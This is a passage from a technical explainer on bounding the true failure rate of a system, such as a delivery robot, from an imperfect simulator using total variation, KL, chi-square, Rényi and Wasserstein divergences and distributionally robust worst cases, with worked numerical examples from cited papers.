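A similar bound holds for the expected loss. Turning Q into P requires moving an amount TV of probability from scenarios whose probability the model overestimates to scenarios whose probability it underestimates. At worst, all of it moves from the least harmful scenario to the most harmful one, so the expected loss changes by at most TV times the range of the loss. In the earlier example with crushed parcels and injuries, an injury counted as 1,000,000 and the expected loss per trip was 1.02. With a total variation of 0.01, the true expected loss could be as high as about 10,000.

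This bound is weak for rare failures because it adds the same amount whatever the simulator's failure rate. With a total variation of 0.01, the bound is about 1 percent if the simulated robot fails once in a million trips, and 1 percent if it never fails. To show that the true rate is below 10⁻⁵, the company would need a total variation below 10⁻⁵.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over real trips:

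KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)].

The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same distribution and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The best-known bound uses total variation. Pinsker's inequality states that TV ≤ √(KL/2), so P(A) ≤ Q(A) + √(KL/2). A KL divergence of 0.01 then adds about 0.07 to the bound on the failure probability, which is far too loose for a robot that should fail only once in a million trips.

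A much better bound comes from looking only at whether a trip fails. Put all failures into one bin and all safe trips into another. Merging scenarios can hide differences between P and Q but can't create any, so the KL divergence between the two-bin distributions is no larger than the original. With p for P(A) and q for Q(A), this means

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(P‖Q).

The bound is the largest p that satisfies the inequality, which a computer can find immediately. For q = 10⁻⁶ and a divergence of 0.01, it is 0.00157. KL divergence alone cannot give a tighter bound, because there is a distribution that reaches this one. It multiplies the probability of every failure under Q by 1,572 and reduces that of every safe trip by about 0.16 percent, which makes its divergence from Q 0.01.

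An error this large is possible even when the gap between the distributions is small because, for small p, the left-hand side is roughly p[log(p/q) − 1]. The factor of 1,572 enters only through its logarithm, 7.4, which is then multiplied by the small number p. For the same reason, a lower failure rate in simulation hardly improves the bound. If the simulated robot failed once in a billion trips instead of once in a million, the bound would fall only from 0.0016 to 0.0008.

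### Chi-square and Rényi divergences

The chi-square divergence squares the differences and divides by the model's probability:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]²/Q(x).

This is the model's average of (ratio − 1)². The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares. Here one factor is the ratio minus 1. The other equals 1 − Q(A) on failures and −Q(A) on safe trips, and its mean square is Q(A)[1 − Q(A)]. The average of their product under Q is exactly P(A) − Q(A), so

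P(A) ≤ Q(A) + √(Q(A)[1 − Q(A)] χ²).

The added term now shrinks as the model's failure rate falls, but only in proportion to the square root of that rate. A chi-square divergence is also harder to keep small than a KL divergence. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a study of importance sampling, points out that rare, very large ratios dominate the chi-square divergence because it squares them, while the logarithm in KL dampens them. One of its examples compares bell curves with variances 1 and ½. If the wider curve is the truth and the narrower one the model, the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but the chi-square divergence is infinite.

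Rényi divergences let the user choose how heavily large ratios count. For an order α above 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α),

where the sum is the model's average of the ratio raised to the power α. As α falls to 1, the divergence normally becomes KL. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and at higher orders the largest ratios count for more and more.

The bound uses Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy–Schwarz to other powers. The failure probability P(A) is the model's average of the ratio multiplied by an indicator that is 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere. Hölder's inequality limits this to the α-th root of the average of ratio^α, multiplied by Q(A)^((α−1)/α). Written in terms of the divergence,

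P(A) ≤ [exp(D_α) Q(A)]^((α−1)/α).

As α grows, the outer exponent approaches 1 and D_α approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. In the limit, P(A) ≤ exp(D_∞) Q(A). This bound follows directly, because if no scenario is more than k times as probable in the world as in the model, then neither is the set of failures. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), which relies on the same inequality, gives two conditions for the constant to be finite at a given order. Here, they mean that the model must give some probability to everything that can happen, and that very large ratios must be rare enough.

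### What a divergence of 0.01 permits

The table shows how large the true failure probability could be if the simulator gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and one of the divergences is guaranteed to be 0.01.

| Divergence equal to 0.01 | Upper bound on P(A) | Multiple of Q(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 10,000 |
| KL, by Pinsker's inequality | 7.1 × 10⁻² | 71,000 |
| KL, exact two-outcome bound | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,600 |
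| Chi-square | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 |

Bounds that add a fixed amount to Q(A) are useless for rare events unless that amount is about as small as the failure rate. The Rényi bounds near the bottom of the table multiply Q(A) instead, but they require a far stronger guarantee. An infinite-order divergence of 0.01 means that no scenario, recorded or not, is more than about 1 percent more frequent in the world than in the simulator. Guaranteeing this would require already knowing the tail of P very well.

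The rows therefore do not describe the same pair of distributions. D_α never falls as α rises, so a model with a KL divergence of 0.01 may have a Rényi divergence of 20, or infinity, at a higher order. Hölder's inequality also gives a slightly loose bound when the divergence is small. At order 10, the bound is 4.0 × 10⁻⁶, while the exact worst case is 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

The 1,600-fold error in the KL row assumes an adversary who puts all the discrepancy into failures, but an example in *Convergence of Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Liu, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that errors this large can also arise when a model simply misses a cluster. The true distribution draws 999 values in 1,000 from a standard bell curve and the remaining one from a second bell curve further out, which the model leaves out. If the second curve is centred six standard deviations away, the total variation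 is 0.001 and the KL divergence about 0.01, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 22. If a value above 5 counts as a failure, the model gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, while the true one is 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 3,000 times higher. The true probability is within a factor of two of the exact KL bound, 1.4 × 10⁻³.

The same paper proves the first guarantee in Rényi divergence for diffusion models. Earlier guarantees used total variation, KL or Wasserstein distance, which can be small despite a mismatch of this kind. The required number of generation steps grows roughly as α³ for high orders α, which seems manageable. The condition on the trained network is harder to meet, because the Rényi guarantee requires a bound on an exponential average of the network's error, to which a few very large errors contribute heavily. The earlier guarantees require only a small mean squared error.

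The theorem also assumes that the tail of the data is no heavier than a Gaussian's. Some such assumption is unavoidable for the Lipschitz networks of the previous section, because they turn Gaussian noise into light-tailed output. Suppose such a model had a finite Rényi divergence of some order above 1 from a true distribution with a power-law tail. By the Hölder bound, the true probability of exceeding t would be at most a constant times a power of the model's probability. That bound falls as fast as a Gaussian tail, and a power law eventually exceeds it, so the divergence must be infinite.

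### The link to training

KL matters despite its weak bound because training usually reduces it. Engineers often fit a generative model by maximum likelihood, which means maximising the average log-probability, the training score from the previous section. The negative of this score is the training loss, or cross-entropy. With enough recordings, the loss equals KL(P‖Q) plus the entropy of P, which reflects how unpredictable the world is and is the same for every model. Lowering the loss by 0.01 therefore lowers the KL divergence by 0.01.

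Suppose the simulator's failure rate is 10⁻⁶ and its loss is 0.01 nats per trip above the lowest possible value. This gap is the sum of the gaps at each time step of the trip. By the exact bound, the true failure rate can be up to about 1,600 times the simulator's. Guaranteeing that the true rate is at most twice the simulator's would require a gap below 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

No company could confirm a gap this small. If the loss varied from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 1 nat, measuring its average to within 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats would take about six trillion trips, while counting failures directly would take a few million. Confirming the gap would also require knowing the lowest possible loss, which is unknown. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a study of language models, notes that the KL divergence cannot be observed and that cross-entropy is only an upper bound on it, because cross-entropy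 also includes all the unpredictability of the data.

A model can also have a high divergence without missing important outcomes. In the same study, models trained on a task where the KL divergence was large still had good coverage, meaning they seldom gave far too little probability to the outputs in the data. Many small deficits in probability can add up to a large divergence even if no single outcome is badly underrated. Learning about failures therefore requires looking at the large probability ratios directly.

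### The bounds applied to the missing hatch

The delivery robot's simulator omits open hatches, which the real robot meets on 1 trip in 100,000. If the simulator is otherwise perfect, the total variation distance between simulated and real trips is 10⁻⁵. Adding this to the simulator's failure rate of 10⁻⁶ gives a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost exactly the true rate. The simplest bound is the best one here because the robot fails on every trip that the simulator omits.

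KL(P‖Q), by contrast, is infinite. The hatch trips contribute 10⁻⁵ × log(10⁻⁵/0), which is infinite no matter how rare those trips are. The chi-square divergence and all Rényi divergences of order above 1 are also infinite. All of these would still be infinite if hatches stood open on half of all trips, so the bounds allow any failure rate up to 1.

The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), averages over trips drawn from the simulator, where there are no hatches. Each simulated trip is 1 − 10⁻⁵ times as common in the world as in the simulator, so the reverse divergence is only about 10⁻⁵. It is infinite in the opposite case, when the model generates something that never happens. A small KL divergence reported in a paper may therefore mean either that the model covers nearly everything in the world or that it generates few impossible things, depending on the direction. The reverse divergence does bound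 the failure rate, and the bound here is a reasonably good 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. But this bound behaves much like the one from total variation, so a reverse divergence of 0.01 would permit a failure rate of about 1 percent.

Maximum likelihood uses the forward direction, so if the model gave hatches zero probability, a single recorded hatch would make the loss infinite and force the model to give them some. If no recording shows a hatch, the measured loss stays finite and nobody notices the error.

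Now suppose the simulator includes hatches with probability 10⁻⁷, so its failure rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the largest ratio is 100. All the divergences are then finite. Total variation is 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ and again gives a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, the true rate. The KL divergence is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats, and its exact bound is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. Chi-square gives a bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, Rényi divergence of order 10 gives 8.7 × 10⁻⁵, and Rényi divergence of infinite order gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

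This nearly reverses the order of the table, apart from Pinsker's inequality, which gives 0.004. In the table, all the divergences had the same value, whereas here each is calculated from the same pair of distributions. The tighter bounds depend on figures that the company could hardly establish, such as a KL divergence of 0.000036. The infinite-order bound needs only the rough claim that no hazard is more than 100 times as common as the simulator assumes. An engineer with city records might defend that claim, at least for hazards that somebody has thought of.

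### Bounds designed for rare events

*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) develops the Rényi bound for models that are easy to analyse but only approximately right. The classical theory relates KL to ordinary averages, such as a mean delay. For rare events, the natural quantity is the logarithm of the probability, because it matters whether an estimate is wrong by a factor of two or a thousand. The Rényi relation has such a logarithm on both sides. When the model's failure rate falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ with the divergence held at 0.01, the order-10 bound falls by a factor of 500, while the exact KL bound only halves.

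Their numerical example is a path that starts at zero and moves like Brownian motion, the limit of very many tiny random steps. After one unit of time, its position has a standard deviation of 1. Failure means rising above 4 at any point during that time. Under the model, which has no drift, the failure probability is 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. The true path may drift by up to 0.1 per unit of time in either direction, and the drift may depend on the position in ways that leave no formula for the failure probability.

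The bound holds at every order, so one can choose the order that makes it lowest. In this example the best order is about 44, and the bound is 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. With a constant upward drift of 0.1, the exact failure probability is 9.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the bound is only 4 percent too high. The exact KL bound is 2.0 × 10⁻³, about twenty times higher. The example is favourable because a limit on the drift also limits the Rényi divergence at every finite order, and nobody has a comparable limit on how a city differs from a learned simulator.

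*Robust bounds and optimization at the large deviations scale for queueing models* (Atar, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2020) uses the method to transfer results from simple models of queues to realistic ones that are much harder to analyse. It also gives a lower bound, which in the notation used here is P(A) ≥ Q(A)^(α/(α−1)) exp(−D_α(Q‖P)), with the divergence in the reverse direction. This bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but a safety case needs the upper bound.

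Definitions of the divergence differ between papers, so readers need to check which one a number uses. Atar, Dupuis and their co-authors divide the logarithm by α(α − 1) instead of α − 1, so their divergence must be multiplied by α to give D_α. They also tend to use P for the model and Q for the truth. In the Brownian example, their divergence is at most 0.005 at every order, so D_α is at most 0.22 at order 44. Using 0.005 as D_α in the bound would give 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is lower than the true failure probability.

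### How sensitive a failure rate is to one parameter

Often the form of a model is settled and only a parameter is in doubt, such as the average grip of the pavement. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) studies how much the failure probability changes with such a parameter. Its sensitivity index is the derivative of log Q(A) with respect to the parameter, which is the relative change in the failure probability per unit change in the parameter.

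The usual tool for such questions is Fisher information. Define the score of a scenario as the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the parameter. The Fisher information, F, is the average squared score, and the sensitivity index equals the average score among failures. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

|sensitivity| ≤ √F × √([1 − Q(A)]/Q(A)).

For rare failures, this limit grows as Q(A)^(−1/2). At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, it is 1,000 times √F, although the true sensitivity is usually modest. The inequality uses only the mean square of the scores, so it has to allow for failures having all the largest scores in the model, and for those scores being enormous.

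Dupuis and colleagues instead apply the Rényi bound to two models whose parameters differ slightly, then let the difference shrink while the order grows. The result is that, for every positive number a,

sensitivity ≤ [log E(exp(a × score)) − log Q(A)]/a,

where E is the average under the model. One chooses the a that gives the lowest value. The rarity of failure now enters through its logarithm, and −log 10⁻⁶ is only 13.8.

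For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, where failure means exceeding a threshold with probability 10⁻⁶, the exact sensitivity to the mean is 4.95. The new bound is √(2 × 13.8), or 5.3, while the Fisher bound is 1,000. (The paper prints 2M + 1 under the root, where M is 13.8, but its own formulas give 2M.) If the mean is 0.01 too low, the model's failure rate is about 5 percent too low, whereas the Fisher bound would allow an error of 1,000 percent.

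One calculation covers every failure set at least as probable as the chosen level, so engineers can identify parameters that hardly matter without simulating each kind of failure. If the scores never exceed some number b, engineers can skip the exponential average and use the bound b × M + √(2FM), which requires only b and the Fisher information. Ordinary simulation can estimate the Fisher information. These results apply only to small changes in parameters the model already has, so they don't cover the missing hatch, which is not a parameter of the robot's simulator.

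### Losses with no upper limit

The total variation bound on expected loss is useless when harm has no maximum, because the range is infinite. A bound associated with Donsker and Varadhan can still work. For a loss L and any positive number c,

E_P[L] ≤ (1/c) {log E_Q[exp(cL)] + KL(P‖Q)}.

To prove the bound, we multiply each scenario's probability under Q by exp(cL) and rescale so that the total is 1. The resulting distribution T gives harmful scenarios more weight than Q does. Then KL(P‖T) = KL(P‖Q) − c E_P[L] + log E_Q[exp(cL)]. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, rearranging gives the bound.

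The bound works well for everyday losses. If the simulator's delivery delays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a KL divergence of 0.01 limits the error in the average delay to 1.4 minutes. For the mixture of crushed parcels and injuries, the same divergence allows the expected loss to rise from 1.02 to about 1,570, with nearly all of that loss coming from injuries. When L is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise, the best choice of c again gives the exact two-outcome KL bound.

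The condition is that E_Q[exp(cL)] is finite for some positive c, so under the model the probability of a large loss must fall at least exponentially as the loss grows. If it falls as a power law, no choice of c works, and a small KL divergence does not limit the expected loss. This is because moving a probability of 1/√ℓ onto losses of at least ℓ adds at least about √ℓ to the expected loss but produces a KL divergence of only about log ℓ/√ℓ, up to a constant factor. As ℓ grows, the added loss goes to infinity while the divergence goes to zero.

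Hölder's inequality covers many of these cases. For a nonnegative loss, the expected loss is at most [exp(D_α) E_Q(L^(α/(α−1)))]^((α−1)/α). At order 10, this requires L^1.11 to have a finite average, as it does for many power laws. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain that the bounds differ because KL limits only the mean of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, while limits on the Rényi divergences restrict how often very large ratios can occur. They suggest calculating both bounds for a failure probability and using the lower one, since the KL bound is tighter for common events and the Rényi bound is tighter for sufficiently rare ones.

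Birrell and colleagues test their method on the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, measured in charging cycles. They bound the failure rate, defined as the average of 1/T for a lifetime of T cycles, which depends strongly on the few batteries that die early. A standard curve fitted to the data gives a rate of 0.00153. They can't use the Donsker–Varadhan bound because exp(c/T) grows so fast near T = 0 that its average is infinite for every positive c. Instead, they assume a power law for how often the likelihood ratio exceeds each value, and set its strength to match an estimated KL divergence of 0.074. The resulting Rényi bound is 0.00194, about 27 percent above the fitted rate. Another plausible assumption about the ratio gives a similar bound, 0.00198.

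The estimate of 0.074 comes from resampling and smoothing the same 124 lifetimes, and Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no estimation method that rigorously applies here. Suppose a manufacturing defect makes 1 battery in 1,000 fail on its first cycle. There is an 88 percent chance that none of the 124 batteries has the defect, but the defect would raise the failure rate by 0.001, to about 0.0025, well above both bounds.

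## The worst distribution within a given distance of the model

Each bound in the previous section limits the expected loss that an imagined adversary can cause. The adversary may replace Q with any distribution up to a stated distance away, and picks the one with the greatest expected loss. These distributions form the ambiguity set, and the stated distance is its radius. Distributionally robust optimisation means choosing the design with the lowest expected loss against this adversary. For example, the delivery company might choose the robot's top speed to minimise the expected loss under whichever distribution is worst for that speed. A safety estimate takes the design as given, so only the adversary's choice of distribution matters.

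The difference between the model and the worst distribution shows which errors a bound guards against. An engineer who sees the worst distribution can judge whether real events could follow it.

### Exponential reweighting in a KL ball

A KL ball contains every distribution whose KL divergence from Q is at most the radius. Here the adversary multiplies the probability of each scenario by exp(cL), where L is its loss, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

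T(x) = Q(x) exp(cL(x)) / E_Q[exp(cL)].

A larger radius allows a larger c. This is the distribution T from the proof of the Donsker–Varadhan bound, and the identity used there also shows that nothing in the ball is worse. For every P,

c E_P[L] = KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(cL)] − KL(P‖T).

The adversary chooses c so that KL(T‖Q) equals the radius. No other P in the ball has a larger first term, and the last term is zero only for T, so T has the greatest expected loss.

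If delivery delays follow a bell curve, the reweighting moves the curve without changing its shape. For the mixture of crushed parcels and injuries, a radius of 0.01 makes c about 7.4 × 10⁻⁶. Injuries then become about 1,570 times as frequent, while the frequency of crushed parcels stays almost the same. When every failure counts as 1, the reweighting multiplies the probability of each failure by the same factor, which gives the exact KL bound for one event.

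*On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) gives the matching formula for Rényi balls. At order α, the factor is (a + bL)^(1/(α−1)), or zero where a + bL is negative, where L is the loss and the constants a and b depend on the radius. At order 2, the factor grows only linearly with the loss, so the worst-case distribution is much less extreme.

In all these balls, the adversary can only multiply the probabilities that Q assigns, so a scenario that Q excludes, such as an open hatch in a simulator without hatches, keeps a probability of zero at every radius. If the simulated robot never failed, the worst-case failure probability would be zero even at a radius of 100. The company's simulator does have some failures, and at a radius of 0.01 its bound of 0.0016 exceeds the true rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But it does so by luck, because the adversary reached that bound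 by multiplying the probabilities of other failures, which the simulator already included.

Engineers face the same problem when they centre the ball on recorded data instead of a model. In *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021) study networks such as power grids, in which each component either works or fails. A network with n components has 2ⁿ states, and the records include only a few of them. A KL ball around the records contains only distributions over states that have already occurred.

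### Moving probability to new scenarios

The Wasserstein distance removes this restriction. To define it, we first choose a distance d(x, y) between any two scenarios. A transport plan is a choice of how much probability to move from each x to each y to turn Q into P. For each plan, we multiply every amount moved by the distance it moves and add up the results. The smallest total over all plans is the Wasserstein distance of order 1. For order 2, we square each d before adding and take the square root of the smallest total, so long moves count relatively more.

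A Wasserstein ball of any positive radius around Q contains distributions that give some probability to scenarios Q excludes, because moving a small enough probability adds little Wasserstein distance, however far it moves.

Suppose the company sets the distance between a trip past a closed hatch and the same trip past an open one at 1. Opening hatches on 1 trip in 100,000 then moves the distribution by 10⁻⁵, so the true distribution lies within 10⁻⁵ of the simulator's. But the adversary may be able to cause more failures within the same distance. Suppose a pedestrian passes within a centimetre of the robot on 1 trip in 1,000, and closing that gap counts as a distance of 0.01. Turning all those trips into collisions also moves the distribution by 10⁻⁵, so the worst-case failure rate is about 10⁻³, some 90 times the true rate.

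The result depends heavily on the distances chosen between scenarios. Subramanyam and colleagues recommend placing scenarios with similar probabilities close together and rarer ones further from normal operation. In their example, a supply network has three unreliable nodes, and each unit of undelivered goods costs 1,000. A planner who relies on the recorded failure frequencies needs at least 1,000 observations to get within 5 percent of the lowest possible cost. Planning for the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001, with distance measured by the number of nodes that differ, gave much better and steadier plans. If all different states are equally far apart, the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation. The worst distribution in the ball then shifts probability only to the single worst state, failure of the whole network, and the resulting plans were never better than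 those based on the raw frequencies.

The company's description of a trip also has to include whether hatches are open. Otherwise, nobody can measure how far a trip with open hatches is from other trips. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that give positive probability to scenarios with zero probability under the model, but only if the description covers those scenarios.

### The enlarged failure set

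When the loss is simply failure or no failure, the adversary's best plan is easy to guess. Each bit of probability moved into A adds the same amount to P(A), so the adversary starts with the near misses, which cost least, and works outwards until the budget runs out. Write d(x, A) for the distance from x to the nearest failure and δ for the radius in the order-1 distance. The adversary converts every scenario up to a margin m, which satisfies

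E_Q[d(X, A); d(X, A) ≤ m] = δ.

The left-hand side is the average distance to failure under Q, with scenarios beyond the margin counted as 0. The worst-case failure probability is then the model's own probability of an enlarged failure set:

largest P(A) = Q(d(X, A) ≤ m).

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove this for a very wide class of scenarios, including whole paths through time. To see why no plan does better, take any plan and any move from x to y in it. Let 1_A(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

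1_A(y) ≤ d(x, y)/m + max(0, 1 − d(x, A)/m).

If y is a failure, d(x, y) is at least d(x, A), so the right-hand side is at least 1. If y is safe, the left-hand side is 0. Now average over the plan. The left-hand side becomes P(A), and the first term on the right becomes at most δ/m. By the definition of m, the last term becomes Q(d(X, A) ≤ m) − δ/m. The two δ/m terms cancel, which leaves the formula. (If Q has a lump of probability exactly at the margin, the adversary converts part of it. If the budget covers everything, the worst case is 1.)

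As an example, let Q be a standard bell curve, let failure mean a value above 5, and let the radius be 10⁻⁴. The model's failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With φ for the density of the bell curve, converting everything between 5 − m and 5 costs

5 × Q(5 − m < X < 5) − φ(5 − m) + φ(5),

which equals 10⁻⁴ when m is about 1.27. The worst-case failure probability is therefore Q(X > 3.73), or 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, about 340 times the model's figure.

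To achieve this, the adversary moves roughly 1 draw in 10,000 by slightly more than 1 on average. Shifting the entire curve by 0.0001 would use the same Wasserstein distance but raise the failure probability by only 0.05 percent, so a small distance is consistent with either change.

The allowed failure probability also depends on the order of the distance. At order 2, a radius of 10⁻⁴ allows a failure probability of only 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, because order 2 gives long moves more weight. Some papers, including Blanchet and Murthy's, apply the radius to the mean squared distance without taking the square root. Under that convention, a radius of 10⁻⁴ allows a failure probability of 9.2 × 10⁻⁵.

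Blanchet and Murthy test the formula on an insurance example where the model is badly wrong. An insurer collects premiums, pays random claims and is ruined if its money runs out within 100 units of time. Claims follow a power law, but the model treats the insurer's reserve as Brownian motion with the same mean and variance. With a starting capital of 200, the Brownian model gives a ruin probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. An approximation that becomes exact for large capital gives about 9 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 20 million times higher. Blanchet and Murthy estimated the radius from a sample of claims. Enlarging the failure set by that radius is equivalent to lowering the starting capital from 200 to 69, and the Brownian model gives the enlarged set a probability of 0.010. That is 11 times too high, but far more useful than the model's original answer. A KL ball of any size around the Brownian model would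 have excluded the true process, because a process that moves in jumps has infinite KL divergence from Brownian motion.

### Computing the worst case by simulation

The formula leaves two numbers to calculate, the margin and the probability of the enlarged set. Both depend on events that are rare under Q, so plain sampling is slow. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026) present what they believe is the first efficient simulation method for the problem. They assume a Gaussian model, an order-2 ball and a convex failure set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

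The program first rotates the coordinates so that the failure nearest the origin lies on the first axis, at a distance r. For a trial margin u, the whole enlarged set then lies beyond r − u on that axis. The program draws the first coordinate just past this point, as r − u + E/(r − u), where E is an exponential random number. It draws the other coordinates from the model, then uses importance sampling weights to correct for the change to the first coordinate. It calculates the weighted average of the squared distance to failure within the margin, and adjusts u until this average equals the squared radius. Finally, it uses the same random numbers to estimate the probability of the enlarged set. Trying another margin only requires transforming these numbers again, so the search needs no new samples.

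Ahn and colleagues prove that the method has vanishing relative error. With a fixed, large number of samples, the relative error shrinks towards zero as failures get rarer, whereas with plain sampling it grows.

They tried the method on a wedge-shaped failure set in two dimensions with a radius of 0.001. When the tip of the wedge is 5 from the origin, the model gives failure a probability of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the worst-case probability is 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. With ten million samples, their estimate had a relative error of 0.04 percent, compared with 20 percent for plain sampling. Their program took nine times as long, but even allowing for this it was about 25,000 times as efficient as plain sampling and nearly three times as efficient as an older kind of importance sampling. With the tip at 2, where the worst-case probability is 0.0024, it was only 3.7 times as efficient as plain sampling. Results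 for a portfolio of options on five assets were similar.

The method cannot yet be used with learned simulators because of its assumptions. Many generative models start from Gaussian noise, but the noise values that lead to failure can form a set of any shape. For example, a robot that may either hit a pedestrian or fall into a hatch has at least two separate regions of failure, and the trips in between may be safe. Blanchet and Murthy's formula still holds in such cases, but using it requires finding the distance from each simulated trip to the nearest failure, which involves a search for individual scenarios.

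### Heavier tails in every ball

The main objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too pessimistic, especially about rare events. Even a very small KL ball around a bell curve Q contains distributions with power-law tails. Replacing a share ε of Q with a distribution H that has such tails gives a mixture whose divergence from Q is at most ε × KL(H‖Q). If KL(H‖Q) is finite, the mixture therefore lies inside any given ball when ε is small enough.

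Let H be Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tail probability falls as the inverse cube of the value. Its KL divergence from the model, a standard bell curve, is 0.65, so a mixture of 1.5 percent H and 98.5 percent the model stays within a radius of 0.01. The mixture's probability of exceeding 5 is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 400 times the model's. Its probability of exceeding 10 is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, while the model's is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴.

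Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (EVT is extreme value theory), calculates how far such distributions can raise tail risk above the model's estimate. His main measure of tail risk is the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst one in a million. If the model has a power-law tail, this average can be arbitrarily large within a KL ball of any radius, as can the expected loss. In a chi-square ball around such a model, the worst-case average grows roughly as the square of the model's average as the outcomes become rarer. The increase is much smaller for light tails. In a chi-square ball around a bell curve, for example, the worst-case average approaches a level about 41 percent above the model's.

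Wasserstein balls penalize light tails most heavily. At order 1 and radius δ, the adversary shifts the worst share β of outcomes outwards by δ/β. For a standard normal distribution and a radius of 10⁻⁴, this raises the average of the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes from 3.96 to 4.96, which seems reasonable, but it raises the average of the worst one in a million from 4.95 to 105.

Failure probabilities show the same effect. If engineers strengthen a machine so that it fails above 10 instead of 5, the model's failure probability drops from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. The worst case at a radius of 10⁻⁴ drops only from 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it shows almost none of the improvement. Ahn and colleagues prove that at order 2 the worst case eventually falls no faster than δ²/r², where r is the distance to failure.

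This pessimism is justified when an engineer knows only that the model is close to the truth on average, because such tails are then possible. A tighter upper bound on the risk requires knowing or assuming more about the tail.

### Assuming a tail

Deo's remedy is to keep the recorded data up to a high threshold and replace everything beyond it with a fitted curve, either a power law or a lighter tail of a standard form, whose exponent is estimated from the largest observations. He then measures divergence as the average of exp(ratio − 1) − ratio, where ratio is the likelihood ratio. This expression grows exponentially for large ratios, so the ball excludes every tail whose exponent makes it heavier than the fitted one.

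With this ball, the worst-case tail average grows at the same rate as the true one over a range of radii and thresholds. The ratio of the two averages tends to 1 for light tails, but for power laws only the ratio of their logarithms does, so the bound may still be several times too high or too low. The guarantee assumes that the true tail keeps one of these two forms however extreme the values get, and that there is enough data to estimate its exponent. It doesn't cover the lognormal distribution, a common model for sizes and costs.

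Deo tested the remedy on samples of 500 observations. When the data had tails of the assumed form, the bound exceeded the true tail average in more than 95 percent of repetitions. When he replaced 10 percent of the draws from a heavy-tailed distribution with lognormal draws, the rate fell to 87 to 93 percent. The bound from an order-1 Wasserstein ball around the raw data exceeded the true average in only 60 to 70 percent of repetitions, so a method that is far too pessimistic in the limit can still be too optimistic with a small sample. On Danish fire-insurance claims, in samples of 200, the remedy's bound fell between the long-run benchmark and the chi-square bound in 26 of 30 cases.

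Blanchet and Murthy's earlier extreme-value paper instead allows heavier tails but limits how much heavier they can be. It fits a standard extreme-value distribution to the largest value in each block of data, such as each year's heaviest daily rainfall, and draws a Rényi ball of order α around the fitted distribution. That distribution's shape parameter, γ, is higher for heavier tails. In the worst case γ becomes γα/(α − 1), whatever the ball's radius. An engineer can therefore choose α so that the worst-case shape matches the upper end of the confidence interval for γ. In a KL ball, by contrast, a power-law tail can become one that falls only logarithmically.

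The example uses 48 years of rainfall data from one site in south-west England. The standard method estimates the daily rainfall exceeded once in 100 years at 99 millimetres, plus or minus 18. With α = 2 and a radius of 0.05, the robust estimate is 132 millimetres. This is higher than a rival method's estimate of 106 millimetres, but lower than the upper end of that method's confidence interval, which is 147 millimetres.

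For a safety case, Blanchet and Murthy's approach seems the better default because it treats the exponent as uncertain. Deo gets a tighter bound by excluding tails with a heavier exponent than the fitted one, even though the data cannot rule them out. His ball does cover events larger than any on record, but it leaves out the true distribution if that distribution has such a tail.

### Where the radius comes from

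All these bounds depend on the radius, and a company can try to get it from sampling theory, from experts or from the model's past errors. Sampling theory gives a radius large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95 percent confidence. For a system with K possible states and N independent observations, Subramanyam and colleagues prove that the radius

D √{[K log(N + 1) + 3]/(2N)}

suffices for an order-1 Wasserstein ball around the recorded frequencies, where D is the greatest distance between two states. Their network of three nodes has K = 8 and D = 3. After 1,000 observations the radius is 0.51, so even if no node had ever failed, the adversary could make one fail half the time. The radius of 0.001 in their illustration would take about 750 million observations.

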